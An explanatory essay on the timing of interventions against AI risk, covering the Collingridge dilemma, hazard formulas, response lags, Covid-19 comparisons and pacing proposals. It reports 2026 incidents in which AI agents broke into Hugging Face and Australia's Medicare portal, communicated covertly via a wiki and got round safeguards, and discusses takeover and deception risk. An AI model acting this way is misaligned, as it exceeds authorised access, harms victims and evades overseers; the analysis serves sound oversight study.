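# When to act against an emerging AI risk, and what delayed coordination costs

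## What it means to act early or late against an AI risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems gain new abilities every few months, and some of those abilities could do serious harm, though nobody knows how much or when. AI companies, the governments that regulate them, and groups of countries that might agree on shared limits all have to decide how long to wait before they step in. If they act immediately, they rely largely on guesses, but if they wait for proof, the harm may already have happened or its cause may have become very hard to remove. Scholars of technology policy have debated this choice since the 1970s, mostly in relation to nuclear power, pollution and cars.

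An intervention is any deliberate step that slows, restricts or makes safer the development or use of an AI system. Some interventions restrict nobody. For example, a government can train inspectors or learn to measure the newest models' capabilities well before it decides whether to limit those models. Rules are more burdensome because they bind companies that would rather do something else. A pause is more burdensome still, and an agreement between states needs the consent of rivals. A developer can hold back its next model without asking anyone, but its competitors carry on. A regulator can bind every company in its territory if it has the legal authority, staff and political support, but it can't bind developers abroad unless other states join in.

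Much of the current debate concerns pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast developers build AI systems above a stated capability. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), a set of proposals from a group of AI forecasters, would apply pacing first to one country and then, if possible, to all of them. The bluntest form is a pause, in which capability research stops for some period while other work, such as safety research, may continue. The group lists a temporary pause as its simplest option, a stopgap that needs little preparation. Its other options let some development continue. A government could reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and for published safety research. It could bar companies from using a model for AI research until about nine months after the model finishes training. Or it could cap the danger directly, for example at a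 1 percent existential risk per company per month, meaning the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) does not count delaying a finished model's public release as pacing, because capabilities inside the company grow as fast as before.

The last useful moment to act depends on the danger. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, lists loss of control over AI systems, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and economic disruption. Misuse requires a user, so a developer can usually still add safeguards up to the day of release. But a developer can lose control of a model before then, because the model can get around its restrictions while running inside the company. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt,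 Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) adds the damage that could come from autonomous agents, which are programs that pursue complex goals by themselves in places like financial markets and essential services. A fault there can spread from one connected system to the next, and the opportunity to act shrinks as companies and utilities connect more of them.

### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British researcher who studied how societies control their technologies, set out the standard version of this timing problem in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that early in a technology's life, people can still change it but know too little about its harms to justify doing so. But "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

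Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that technologies get harder to control over time because of who gains and who loses from them. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete and go to particular people, while the harms tend to arrive late and fall on everybody a little. By the time regulators can say what needs fixing, the technology has owners and users with a stake in keeping it as it is. For example, societies put millions of polluting cars on the road before they started to clean them up.

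Both halves of the dilemma look severe for AI. Researchers can predict fairly well that a larger training run will improve a model's average performance, but they cannot predict which particular abilities it will bring. Kolt and colleagues give the example of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that the mathematician Terence Tao expected to be beyond AI for at least several years. Earlier models had solved 2 percent of them, but OpenAI's o3, now an old model, solved over 25 percent. AI may also go quickly from being poorly understood to being entrenched. According to Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, AI models went from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies in four years.

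Kolt and colleagues also go further than Collingridge, arguing that late control may fail no matter how much money or effort goes into it. They compare it to closing borders in a pandemic, which works best before the infection has spread, when officials know least about it, and may achieve very little a few weeks later. On this view, the case for forceful intervention can weaken even as the evidence of danger grows, which is a problem for anyone who plans to wait for that evidence.

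Parson counts many regulatory successes over four decades, which contradict the dilemma's literal implication that regulation always fails. Some involved new technologies that did their damage through pollutants regulators already understood. Nuclear power has a good safety record, even though Collingridge thought it showed his dilemma most strongly. Parson credits layers of redundant protection and the small number of facilities, each with competent operators. The hard cases, in his account, involve newly discovered mechanisms of harm, harms that depend on how people respond to the technology, and capabilities too diffuse to define.

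General-purpose AI seems to be one of the hard cases for knowledge. Control looks easier, at least for now, because only a few companies work at the frontier and regulators know where to find them. But Parson's optimism is conditional. Controls that lag behind and then catch up count as a success only if nature can tolerate the delay and nothing collapses suddenly or irreversibly in the meantime. An irreversible loss of control over AI would violate that condition.

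Collingridge wanted people to keep their decisions correctable rather than try harder to forecast. They could do this by holding several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate error, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of his argument. Collingridge's advice fits frontier AI poorly, because the concentration that makes developers easy to regulate also leaves society dependent on a handful of very large projects.

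### Acting too early and acting too late

Acting too early means giving up benefits that could be large. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He runs a company that sells AI, so one may discount the figure, but losing even a fraction of that benefit to delay would be a serious loss. An early rule may also aim at the wrong target, because nobody yet understands how the harm would come about. And it may slow development when extra time is least useful. The AI Futures Project makes this criticism of one of its own proposals, which would let companies use only a fixed share of their computing power for capability research. Most of the extra time would come while the models are still fairly weak. The group would rather have that time later, when haste is more dangerous and more capable AIs could help with the safety work. A front-runner has a limited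 lead over its closest rival, so any months of that lead it uses early won't be available later.

Acting too late means suffering the harm and often losing the means to respond to it. A society can deal with the damage from a recoverable harm and write better rules, as it did with car exhaust, but it gets no second attempt after a permanent one. This is why the AI Futures Project wants assessors to estimate risk in advance instead of learning from accidents.

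Acting too early is only partly reversible. A legislature can repeal a premature rule, but repeal does not restore a lead already lost or bring back people who died waiting for a treatment. Still, there is some reason to expect that acting too late is the more common error. Parson describes work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries, where nobody knows exactly how much fishing the stock can bear. Political pressure pushes officials to resolve the uncertainty in favour of a bigger catch, and the fishery suffers. Companies with large investments in AI have a similar interest in reading unclear evidence optimistically.

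The same measure can be early against one danger and late against another. A pause that begins after criminals have a capable hacking model comes too late to prevent that misuse, but it may come years before any model could escape human control.

### Hazard arithmetic

Comparing a month of delay now with a month of delay later requires a common unit. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, takes one from models of environmental disaster. The hazard is the chance per month that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Hazards add up over time, and their sum over a period is the cumulative hazard, H. The probability P of a catastrophe within the period is then

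P = 1 − e^(−H)

where e is about 2.718. A hazard of 1 percent a month for a year makes a cumulative hazard of 12 × 0.01 = 0.12 and a probability of about 11 percent. The result falls a little short of 12 percent because each later month counts only if the earlier months went well. Over longer periods the gap widens.

| Hazard per month | Months | Cumulative hazard | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
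| 0.01 | 12 | 0.12 | 11% |
| 0.01 | 60 | 0.60 | 45% |
| 0.01 | 120 | 1.20 | 70% |
| 0.03 | 12 | 0.36 | 30% |

The bottom row shows the combined risk from three companies if each ran the 1 percent monthly risk in the AI Futures Project's example. The group calls that threshold enormously high in one sense and compares it with the American aviation standard of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

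The same cut in cumulative hazard lowers the probability of catastrophe more when the total hazard is small. Taking 0.1 off a total of 0.12 lowers the probability from 11 percent to 2 percent, while taking 0.1 off a total of 1.39 lowers it only from 75 percent to 72 percent.

Although the formula is exact, its inputs are judgments. The AI Futures Project uses an illustrative 75 percent chance of an irreversible AI takeover if development runs at full speed from the first AI that fully automates coding to one that beats top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10 percent. The questions are not identical, but when converted to cumulative hazard, the estimates differ by a factor of 13 to 27. The hazard can also change. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a dice roll with fixed odds,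 because safeguards, careful training and a willingness to hold a model back all change the odds.

### State hazard and step hazard

Whether slowing down helps depends on where the hazard comes from. Gan uses the distinction between state hazard and step hazard that the philosopher Nick Bostrom drew in 2014. State hazard accrues for as long as a system of a given capability exists or is in use. For example, an AI agent with access to a hospital's computer network may malfunction or be hijacked in any month it operates. Step hazard accrues with each advance to a more capable system, however fast the developer makes the advance. For example, a company that trains a model much stronger than any before it finds out only afterwards whether the model will try to deceive its testers. The company takes that risk once, whether it spent six months or two years developing the model.

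As a hypothetical example, suppose the current generation of models carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, the move to the next generation carries a step hazard of 0.10, and the move takes 12 months at full speed. The cumulative hazard is 0.12 + 0.10 = 0.22, which gives a probability of 20 percent. At half speed the move takes 24 months. The state hazard doubles to 0.24 while the step hazard stays at 0.10, so slowing down raises the probability to 29 percent.

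Gan's general formula, for a path on which nobody learns anything about safety, has the same shape:

H = ∫ h(F) t′(F) dF + ∫ k(F) dF

F is the capability of the best model, which runs from 0 at the start of the period to 1 at the end. At capability F, h(F) is the state hazard per month, t′(F) is the number of months spent per unit of capability gained, and k(F) is the step hazard per unit gained. The speed of progress enters the formula only through t′(F), which is in the state term.

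Safety research changes the result. Gan uses a stock, S, to represent knowledge of how to test models, see inside them and align them (make them pursue the goals their developers intend). The stock multiplies both kinds of hazard by e^(−S), so adding about 0.69 to it halves them. In the invented example, the slow path becomes the safer one if the extra year of research lowers hazard over the whole stretch by more than about 35 percent. If the research halves it, the total falls to 0.17 and the probability to 16 percent. When a hurried team tests less, Gan counts this as a lower S rather than a direct effect of speed on step hazard, because the team takes the same step with less knowledge.

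A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but state hazard continues because the existing models keep running. If the main worry is a model already in use, the fitting response is to withdraw it, as the AI Futures Project recommends when a developer catches a model misbehaving.

### The question in late 2026

By the end of November 2026, companies and legislators were facing this choice. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reported that OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got round its safeguards, and that Anthropic had put off training its next model until at least January without an incident prompting it. More than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter in favour of developing tools for pacing AI development. OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how far AI should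 surpass human intelligence. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wanted legislation to slow development but called a full stop infeasible and undesirable, while Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

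## How time is lost between the first sign of danger and an effective response

All the measures that companies and legislators were weighing in late 2026 would take more than a day to work once chosen. The response lag is the time from the first sign of a danger to the moment a response takes effect, and it has six parts. Somebody has to notice the danger (detection) and work out who or what is behind it (attribution). The people who know must tell the people who need to know (disclosure). Someone with authority chooses a response (decision), others carry it out (implementation), and the danger then takes some time to fall (effect). The parts can overlap or happen in a different order. For example, a victim may announce an attack before anybody knows who the attacker was.

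Incidents at three AI companies in 2026 provide dates for the earlier parts of the delay between warning and response. In each case, AI agents went beyond what their developer had authorised during training or testing.

| Incident | Began | Developer's disclosure | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents | July 11 | July 20 | 9 days |
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | June 18 | September 10 | 84 days |
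| Anthropic's evaluation breaches | April | July 30 | 3 to 4 months |
| Google's evaluation breach | May | September | 3 to 5 months |

The 84-day figure, from Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, mixes American and Australian dates. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline built from emails tabled in the Australian parliament, puts the breach in the early morning of June 19 local time, which makes the gap 83 days. The table probably makes the industry look better than it is, because it includes only incidents that somebody has found.

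### Detection and attribution

Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before the breach was detected. OpenAI had a record of the breach by August 12 Australian time, 54 days after it happened. Nobody had been watching the agent as it worked. OpenAI found the breach in a retrospective review of billions of training and evaluation runs, prompted by the Hugging Face attack, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Without that attack, the Medicare breach might have stayed hidden much longer. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the Australians might never have discovered it themselves.

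The volume of records makes this kind of search slow and expensive. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* gives the cost as more than $500,000 a day, for about 50 petabytes of data and 7,000 dedicated processors. Monitoring agents live is much faster. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), Kwon testified that OpenAI now has an alarm for unexpected internet contact, which enabled the company to tell the state of New South Wales about another intrusion within 48 hours. This is the company's own account of a single case, but it suggests that much of the 54 days was avoidable.

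The delay in the Hugging Face case had a different cause. Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets, and OpenAI's agents broke into its systems between July 11 and July 13 while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident describes several earlier signals. On about May 26, an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they weren't allowed to. Security tools raised alerts on June 27 and July 5. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. OpenAI discovered the attack and began containment nine days after it started, which was 55 days after May 26. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of those signals could have prompted an earlier response.

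Attribution took less time, partly by luck. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it, but it did not know whose agent it was. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data. The two companies did not compare evidence until July 20, after a new alert inside OpenAI, when they found that they were investigating the same event. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* counts five days between the victim's public statement and OpenAI's. Each company had evidence the other lacked, and Hugging Face saw OpenAI's only because OpenAI volunteered it, which a criminal group would not have done.

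### Disclosure and decision

After OpenAI recorded the Medicare breach, it waited another 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Kwon said the company wanted to understand more of the facts first, and he now thinks it better to warn people with partial information. Publicity about an open vulnerability helps other attackers, which can be a good reason to delay a public warning but not to delay telling the owner privately. OpenAI eventually emailed a public inbox that staff at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, checked once a day. They saw the message about 36 hours later. The prime minister's office heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

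No law required OpenAI to disclose quickly. Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach* reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged to the Australian parliament that notification was at their own discretion. Companies with that discretion tend to delay, because disclosure embarrasses them and mostly benefits others. In one case, OpenAI's agents had been using a German wiki to pass messages, and their activity stopped abruptly after visitors linked to OpenAI looked at the site. Researchers inferred that staff had found out and shut the agents down, Fortune (2026) reported. The evidence for this is circumstantial, but OpenAI discussed the matter publicly only after a press report. The company wrote on X that the industry had no clear standard for reporting such behaviour, Raphael Satter reported for Reuters.

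How quickly responders acted depended on how they classified what they saw. On June 27, OpenAI's on-call staff traced the alert to the cybersecurity test and advised that there was no need to stop it. On July 5, they found that an internal service had been seriously compromised, took it offline and repaired it. They treated the event as a security fault, so the tests resumed on July 7 and agents were back on the internet the next day. On July 19, by contrast, responders began shutting the test down about five and a half hours after the alert. In Australia, officials rated the breach as low impact and spent a weekend and two working days confirming it. They took the portal offline on the evening of September 15, 88 days after the agent got in.

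### Implementation and effect

Even within one company, a response takes time to reach everything it should. OpenAI had blocked the test by July 20 and reported that the related models' work had been shut down by July 23. On July 25 it stopped all training and use of the model mainly responsible, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. The broader pauses in training came later.

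Governments take far longer to act. On November 10, the Australian government accepted every recommendation of its review, including mandatory reporting, but its statement gave no deadlines or penalties and did not define when a model is out of control. In September, a minister hoped to introduce bills in parliament by the end of the year, but by November the plan was to introduce them in 2027.

The European Union's AI Act took longer still. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it became law in August 2024. The Commission could enforce its rules against general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and agents, only from August 2026, more than five years after the proposal. The original proposal had no specific rules for such models. Negotiators added them while ChatGPT was changing what people thought AI was, so a quicker law might have covered the wrong systems. Illinois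 moved faster with SB 315, which the governor signed in July 2026, but the audits under it do not start until 2028.

Some of this time is useful. Regulators have to hire people who understand the models, auditors need standards to audit against, and companies need to know what counts as compliance. Kolt and colleagues note that the EU law lets officials change parts of it without passing a new law, which should make later changes faster. They also note that nobody has specified what information would lead the EU to use its power to reclassify a system as high-risk. Officials can therefore still take a long time to decide that the evidence is good enough.

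An audit reduces the danger only after the auditor finds a problem and the company fixes it. Nobody has measured this last part of the delay for frontier AI, and estimates that stop at the date a law takes effect leave it out.

### What growth does to a lag

A lag in responding can be serious when a technology improves quickly, even if the same lag would be harmless in a slower industry. One common measure of AI progress is task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the hardest tasks that a system completes about half the time. If task length doubles every d months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/d) over a lag of L months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold during a 12-month lag. If systems could handle a day's work when the danger first appeared, they could handle more than a week's work by the time a rule took effect.

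| Lag | Growth if task length doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 84 days | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | 8 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | 23 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | 64 times | 11 times |

Audits under the Illinois law start about 18 months after its signing. The result depends heavily on the doubling time, as the two columns show, and forecasts of the doubling time have often been wrong.

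Suppose that the hazard grew at the same pace as task length. Starting from h₀ per month, the cumulative hazard over the lag would be

H = h₀ × (d / ln 2) × (2^(L/d) − 1)

If the risk of catastrophe starts at 0.1 percent a month and doubles every four months (both numbers are invented), a 12-month lag carries about a 4 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 1.2 percent if the monthly risk stayed constant. A 24-month lag carries a 30 percent chance, compared with 2.4 percent at constant risk.

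There is no good reason to assume that hazard follows task length. Task length describes what a system can do in a test, while harm also depends on who can use the system, what it can reach, what it tends to do, and how well its targets defend themselves. OpenAI reran its cybersecurity test after the Hugging Face attack and found that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when the model worked with the instructions and controls of the public ChatGPT product. These are the company's own figures, from one test, but a hundredfold fall is more than six halvings, with no change in the model's underlying ability. Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated", so an older agent with the same access might have managed it.

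Harm can also grow faster than capability. A system that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack does little damage, but a slightly better one completes the attack. A regulator can therefore use a task-length curve to roughly estimate how outdated a rule will be when it takes effect, but not how much harm will have occurred by then.

### The argument that delay costs multiply

Kolt and colleagues argue that acting early is sometimes the better choice even on an ordinary cost-benefit analysis. When a fault spreads through connected systems, each failure causes others, so the harm from delay multiplies and can end up orders of magnitude greater. The burdens of early action, such as extra safeguards after worrying interim test results, usually just add up. If the harm grows quickly enough, then by their argument the usual objection that precaution gives up benefits to avoid unproven harms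 fails.

In a made-up example, irreversible damage stands at 1 unit today and doubles every four months, while a precaution causes losses of 1 unit a month. Waiting 12 months to take the precaution avoids 12 units of those losses and adds 7 units of damage, while waiting 20 months avoids 20 and adds 31. The break-even point is about 16 and a half months. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that the danger is real, it moves to about 34 months. A tenfold drop in probability therefore only about doubles the break-even wait, which is the strongest point in favor of acting early. But for the first year or so, waiting still avoids more losses than it adds, even though the damage grows exponentially.

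The case for early action also depends on the growth continuing, but faults run out of systems to spread to, and people disconnect affected systems once they notice. The burdens of early action aren't always additive either. Extra safeguards on one model are a small burden, but a general pause may make the front-runner lose a lead it can't regain. Kolt and colleagues limit their claim to risks that spread swiftly and exponentially, and leave later work to determine which AI risks do.

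Two of the 2026 incidents differed in how much damage a delay could add. In the Hugging Face attack, one agent found a way in and shared it, and hundreds of others were using it within hours. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the research groups METR and Redwood Research counted about 700 agents in the attack. A day's delay in responding could multiply the damage. In the Medicare case, one agent copied some non-public statistics and files, and OpenAI found no sign that it kept its access. The delay was inexcusable, but the known damage did not grow during it. Australia did face the risk that a more harmful attacker would use the same opening in the meantime.

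### Acting a week earlier against Covid-19

The best measurements of delay under exponential growth come from the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Differential effects of intervention timing on COVID-19 spread in the United States*, Pei, Kandula and Shaman (2020) used travel data to model how the virus spread within and between American counties, and fitted the model to reported cases and deaths up to May 3, 2020. Transmission had begun to fall in mid-March, when Americans started to keep their distance. The researchers then reran the model with that fall one or two weeks earlier and nothing else changed.

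In their preprint's model, acting one week earlier prevented about 36,000 deaths, or 55 percent of those reported by May 3, and acting two weeks earlier prevented about 54,000, or 83 percent. Each week of delay multiplied deaths by roughly the same factor. Acting one week earlier left 45 percent of the deaths, and a second week with the same effect would have left 45 percent of those, or 20 percent of the total, close to the model's 17 percent.

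The UK's official Covid-19 Inquiry (2025) similarly found that locking down on March 16, 2020, instead of March 23, would have cut deaths in England in the first wave, up to July 1, by 48 percent, or about 23,000. It also thought that lighter restrictions even earlier might have made the lockdown shorter or unnecessary. If so, early action would have been less disruptive as well as more effective. The Inquiry did not claim that deaths over the whole pandemic would have fallen by the same number, because that total also depended on later events.

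The English figure agrees with a model that Knock and colleagues published in 2021, in *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic in England*. They fitted it to regional data from hospitals, care homes and the community, and estimated that acting a week earlier would have reduced first-wave deaths from 48,600 to 25,600. Their uncertainty interval for the lower figure was 15,900 to 38,400, so acting earlier could have prevented between about 10,000 and 33,000 deaths.

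All of these numbers come from rerunning a model, and they can't be tested against what would really have happened in March 2020. The models assume that people would have complied just as well a week earlier, when there had been fewer deaths to frighten them. Pei and colleagues acknowledge this, and add that uncertainty, economic worries and the mechanics of government all make early action harder than it is in a simulation. In *Inferring UK COVID-19 fatal infection trajectories from daily mortality data*, the statistician Simon Wood (2021) worked backwards from deaths to infections and concluded that infections in Britain were probably already falling before the lockdown began. If he is right, voluntary caution caused some of the fall in infections that the models attribute to the legal order. That weakens the claim that the date of the order mattered so much, though an earlier fall in contact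 could still have saved many lives.

AI differs from an epidemic in several ways that weaken the comparison. An epidemic grows because infected people infect others, whereas AI capability grows because companies buy computing power and pay researchers. That growth can slow for ordinary business reasons, although it could become more like an epidemic's if AI systems do AI research. Epidemiologists also had daily death counts, and they knew these would reflect a change in infections about three weeks later. There is no such count for the risk of losing control of an AI system.

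A pause in AI development also differs from a lockdown in that it leaves existing models as capable as they were, while a lockdown that works reduces the number of infections. Delay is therefore worse for AI in one respect, because a late pause holds the danger at a high level, whereas a late lockdown would still have lowered it. But officials in March 2020 knew what they were fighting and had a measure that worked. Frontier AI has no equally well-tested measure, and introducing an ineffective one a week earlier gains nothing. The Covid-19 studies therefore support the claim that days matter when an AI harm spreads from system to system and someone has a response that stops it.

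### What prepared plans could shorten

Some time is lost because people are working out for the first time what to do and whom to call. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that AI companies' safety policies concentrate on preventing failures and barely cover what happens between organisations when prevention fails. A company may have set the triggers for its own precautions, but the cloud provider, the hospital and the ministry don't know what it will do when one is met. Each hesitates because it can't predict what the others will do. Mengesha cites experiments on climate cooperation by Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg, in which groups contributed too little when they did not know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

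Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible crises, and AI developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan in advance, stating their threshold for acting, the action they would take, and the money and staff committed to it. The authority would check the plans for gaps and conflicts. To discourage empty promises, companies could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act when their own threshold was crossed. Mengesha borrows from public health and nuclear safety. Under the International Health Regulations, states must report certain disease outbreaks within a fixed time, and nuclear regulators share a scale of incident severity so that nobody has to argue about terms during an emergency.

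In 2026, a filed plan with a named contact and a deadline could have shortened the response to the Medicare breach. Of the 88 days between the breach and the closing of the portal, about 35 came after OpenAI had recorded the breach: 29 until the email, and nearly six more inside the Australian government. A plan could have removed most of those 35 days, but not the 54 in which nobody had noticed the breach. At Hugging Face, a shared channel might have shortened the search for the attacker, but OpenAI's worst delays were internal. To reduce them, the company is now writing severity levels for signs of misbehaviour and deciding who may stop a test. Any trigger in a response plan also has to go off early enough to leave time for the stages that planning can't shorten.

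Nobody has tried the registry, so there is no evidence yet that it works. Mengesha expects some organisations to file plans that they have neither the means nor the intention to carry out, and others to mistake a filed plan for readiness. Companies might push to keep awkward scenarios out of the library. He also thinks that rivalry between states rules out a global version for now, and would start within one country or between a few willing companies. The minimum version needs only a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review the plans and regular exercises. One exercise with Services Australia before September might have revealed that staff checked the inbox for security warnings only once a day.

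## When an extra month lowers risk and when it raises it

A fast response helps only if slowing down at that moment makes people safer, and sometimes it doesn't. In an extra month, safety researchers can learn things that protect people from every later model. But existing models, which may already be dangerous, also run for another month. When progress is fast, which of these effects is larger can change within a year and a half.

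### The value of a month

Gan puts the trade-off into a short formula. Suppose a company stops improving its models for a month and then continues on exactly the path it would have followed. The value of a month, meaning the cumulative hazard that the delay saves, is

v = mA − w

Here A is the total hazard that would build up between now and the end of the period if the company didn't pause. The safety knowledge gained in a month's pause lowers all of the later hazard by roughly a fraction m, so the month removes about mA of hazard. The pause also adds w, the hazard of standing still, which is all state hazard. A pause lowers the chance of catastrophe if mA is larger than w. If researchers learn nothing during the month, m is zero and the pause only adds risk.

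Gan applies the formula to the AI Futures Project's takeoff period, which runs from the Automated Coder, an AI that fully automates software engineering, to an AI that outperforms top experts at nearly everything. At full speed it lasts 18 months and carries the group's 75 percent risk of an irreversible AI takeover. That probability corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 1.386, so A is 1.386 on the first day. A month of safety research at the usual level takes 8.3 percent off all later hazard, which makes m 0.086. The first model is not very dangerous, and w is only 0.002. The first month of delay is therefore worth

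v = 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002 = 0.117

The later rows of this table follow from the same formulas.

| Month of takeoff | Hazard still ahead (A) | Saved by a month's research (mA) | Hazard of standing still (w) | Value of the month (v) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.386 | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.117 |
| 12 | 1.229 | 0.106 | 0.018 | 0.088 |
| 15 | 1.048 | 0.090 | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| 17 | 0.660 | 0.057 | 0.183 | −0.126 |

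The value of an extra month drops below zero at month 15.9, because by then the current model is dangerous to keep running and less hazard remains for new knowledge to prevent. The change is sudden because growing computing power and better AI researchers both speed up development. Models take 15 months to cover the first half of the capability range and three months to cover the second half, which contains three quarters of the total hazard.

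A pause lowers risk more if the company uses its idle research computers for safety work. The first month's benefit is then 0.255, and extra months keep lowering risk until month 16.7. If the company instead gives all its computing power to customers, researchers learn at half the usual rate and extra months stop lowering risk at month 14.8.

Each extra month of a pause lowers hazard by less than the month before, because earlier research has left less hazard to remove. In Gan's exact formula, a 12-month pause at the start lowers cumulative hazard about 7.48 times as much as its first month alone, or 7.48 × 0.117 ≈ 0.875. The remaining hazard is 0.511, which gives a 40 percent chance of catastrophe.

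### Where the numbers come from

The 75 and 40 percent figures are examples from the AI Futures Project, not findings. The group stressed that it was highly uncertain about how fast takeoff would be and how hard alignment would be. It guessed that outside risk assessors and legal risk limits could reduce the risk from 75 percent to around 40 percent while keeping the United States ahead of China.

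Nobody has measured m, which is how much a month of safety research reduces the hazard, so Gan treated the group's regime as a 12-month pause at the start of takeoff and solved for the m that would bring the risk down to the group's guess of 40 percent. If the group had guessed 60 percent, the same calculation would have given an m of about 0.037, less than half the value he got. Gan chose several other inputs for illustration, including an even split between state and step hazard.

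Many people think 75 percent is far too high. Gan reran the scenario with full-speed risks of 25, 10 and 5 percent, assuming the pause cuts hazard by the same proportion each time. The second and third columns below apply his formula to those cases, and the last column gives the monthly ceiling on hazard he matched to each.

| Risk at full speed | Value of the first month | Risk after a 12-month pause at the start | Matching ceiling on hazard per month |
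|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.117 | 40% | 0.0492 |
| 25% | 0.024 | 10% | 0.0102 |
| 10% | 0.009 | 4% | 0.0037 |
| 5% | 0.004 | 2% | 0.0018 |

The month after which a longer pause no longer lowers risk is the same in every row, because A and w shrink together. An optimist and a pessimist who disagree only about the overall level of danger should therefore agree about when a pause would do the most good. They may still disagree about whether to pause. If the starting risk is 5 percent, a year's pause lowers it by about 3 percentage points, and someone could reasonably think that too little to justify the pause.

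### If safety research achieves little

If safety research achieves nothing, a steady slowdown only adds state hazard, as in the earlier half-speed example. Gan tested two of the proposals for pacing American companies under this assumption, each set to cause a one-year delay. Requiring companies to reserve minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research raised the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points. Making them do AI research with old models raised it by 16.8 points, because most of that delay comes late in takeoff, when each month is most dangerous.

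A pause at the start of takeoff still lowered the risk, by 4.7 points. The company resumed with more computing power, so it spent less time with each of the later, more dangerous models. This result holds only if step hazard stays the same when development speeds up, and the worry about overhang is that it would not. A 12-month pause starting at month 15, however, raised the risk by 7.7 points.

The case for an extra month therefore depends heavily on m. Amodei says current models have greatly raised the productivity of safety research in the past few years. He may be right, but a regulator can't use that claim in the formula without some idea of how much hazard the research removes.

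### When a later pause is better

The best time to pause is the very start of takeoff if, as assumed so far, m is constant and what researchers learn from the first model protects people equally well from the last. Either assumption could be wrong. Stronger models may make better research assistants and better test subjects, and Bostrom's models of when to launch superintelligence also allow for this. Methods that work on one generation may also fail on the next. For example, researchers may learn to catch a model's lies by reading its written reasoning, but its successors may reason in a form that nobody can read.

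Gan compared start dates for a 12-month pause in which the research computers it idles are used for safety work. He assumed that a month of research becomes three times as productive by the end of takeoff, that half of what researchers know loses its value during takeoff, or both.

| Research productivity at the end of takeoff | Knowledge that keeps its value | Best month to start | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk from the best start |
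|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as at the start | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times the start | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Same as at the start | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
| Three times the start | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Tripling productivity alone doesn't justify waiting. A later pause produces more knowledge, but it comes after some of the hazard has passed and while a more dangerous model is running. Fading knowledge alone moves the best date by two months but barely lowers the risk. Waiting clearly helps only when both effects are present, and even then it lowers the risk from 30 percent to 27.

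In these four cases, starting a pause somewhat too early therefore adds little risk, but starting it too late can add a lot. Under the first row's assumptions, a 12-month pause leaves a 15 percent risk if it starts at month 0 and 31 percent if it starts at month 12. Starting at month 17 raises the risk to 81 percent, which is worse than not pausing at all. Someone who aims for the best month but responds slowly could start that late.

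Pausing at once loses more, compared with waiting for the best time, if takeoff is slower. Gan repeated the comparison with a takeoff of 36 months. With both changes in place, the best time to start the pause moved to month 26, and waiting until then gained 6 points instead of 3.

### The case for slowing late

The AI Futures Project's criticism of fixed compute shares reflects its view that time is most valuable late in takeoff, because haste is more dangerous then and smarter AIs can help with both alignment research and governance. The group would rather limit risk directly, so that companies could move quickly while risk was low but would have to slow down as it rose.

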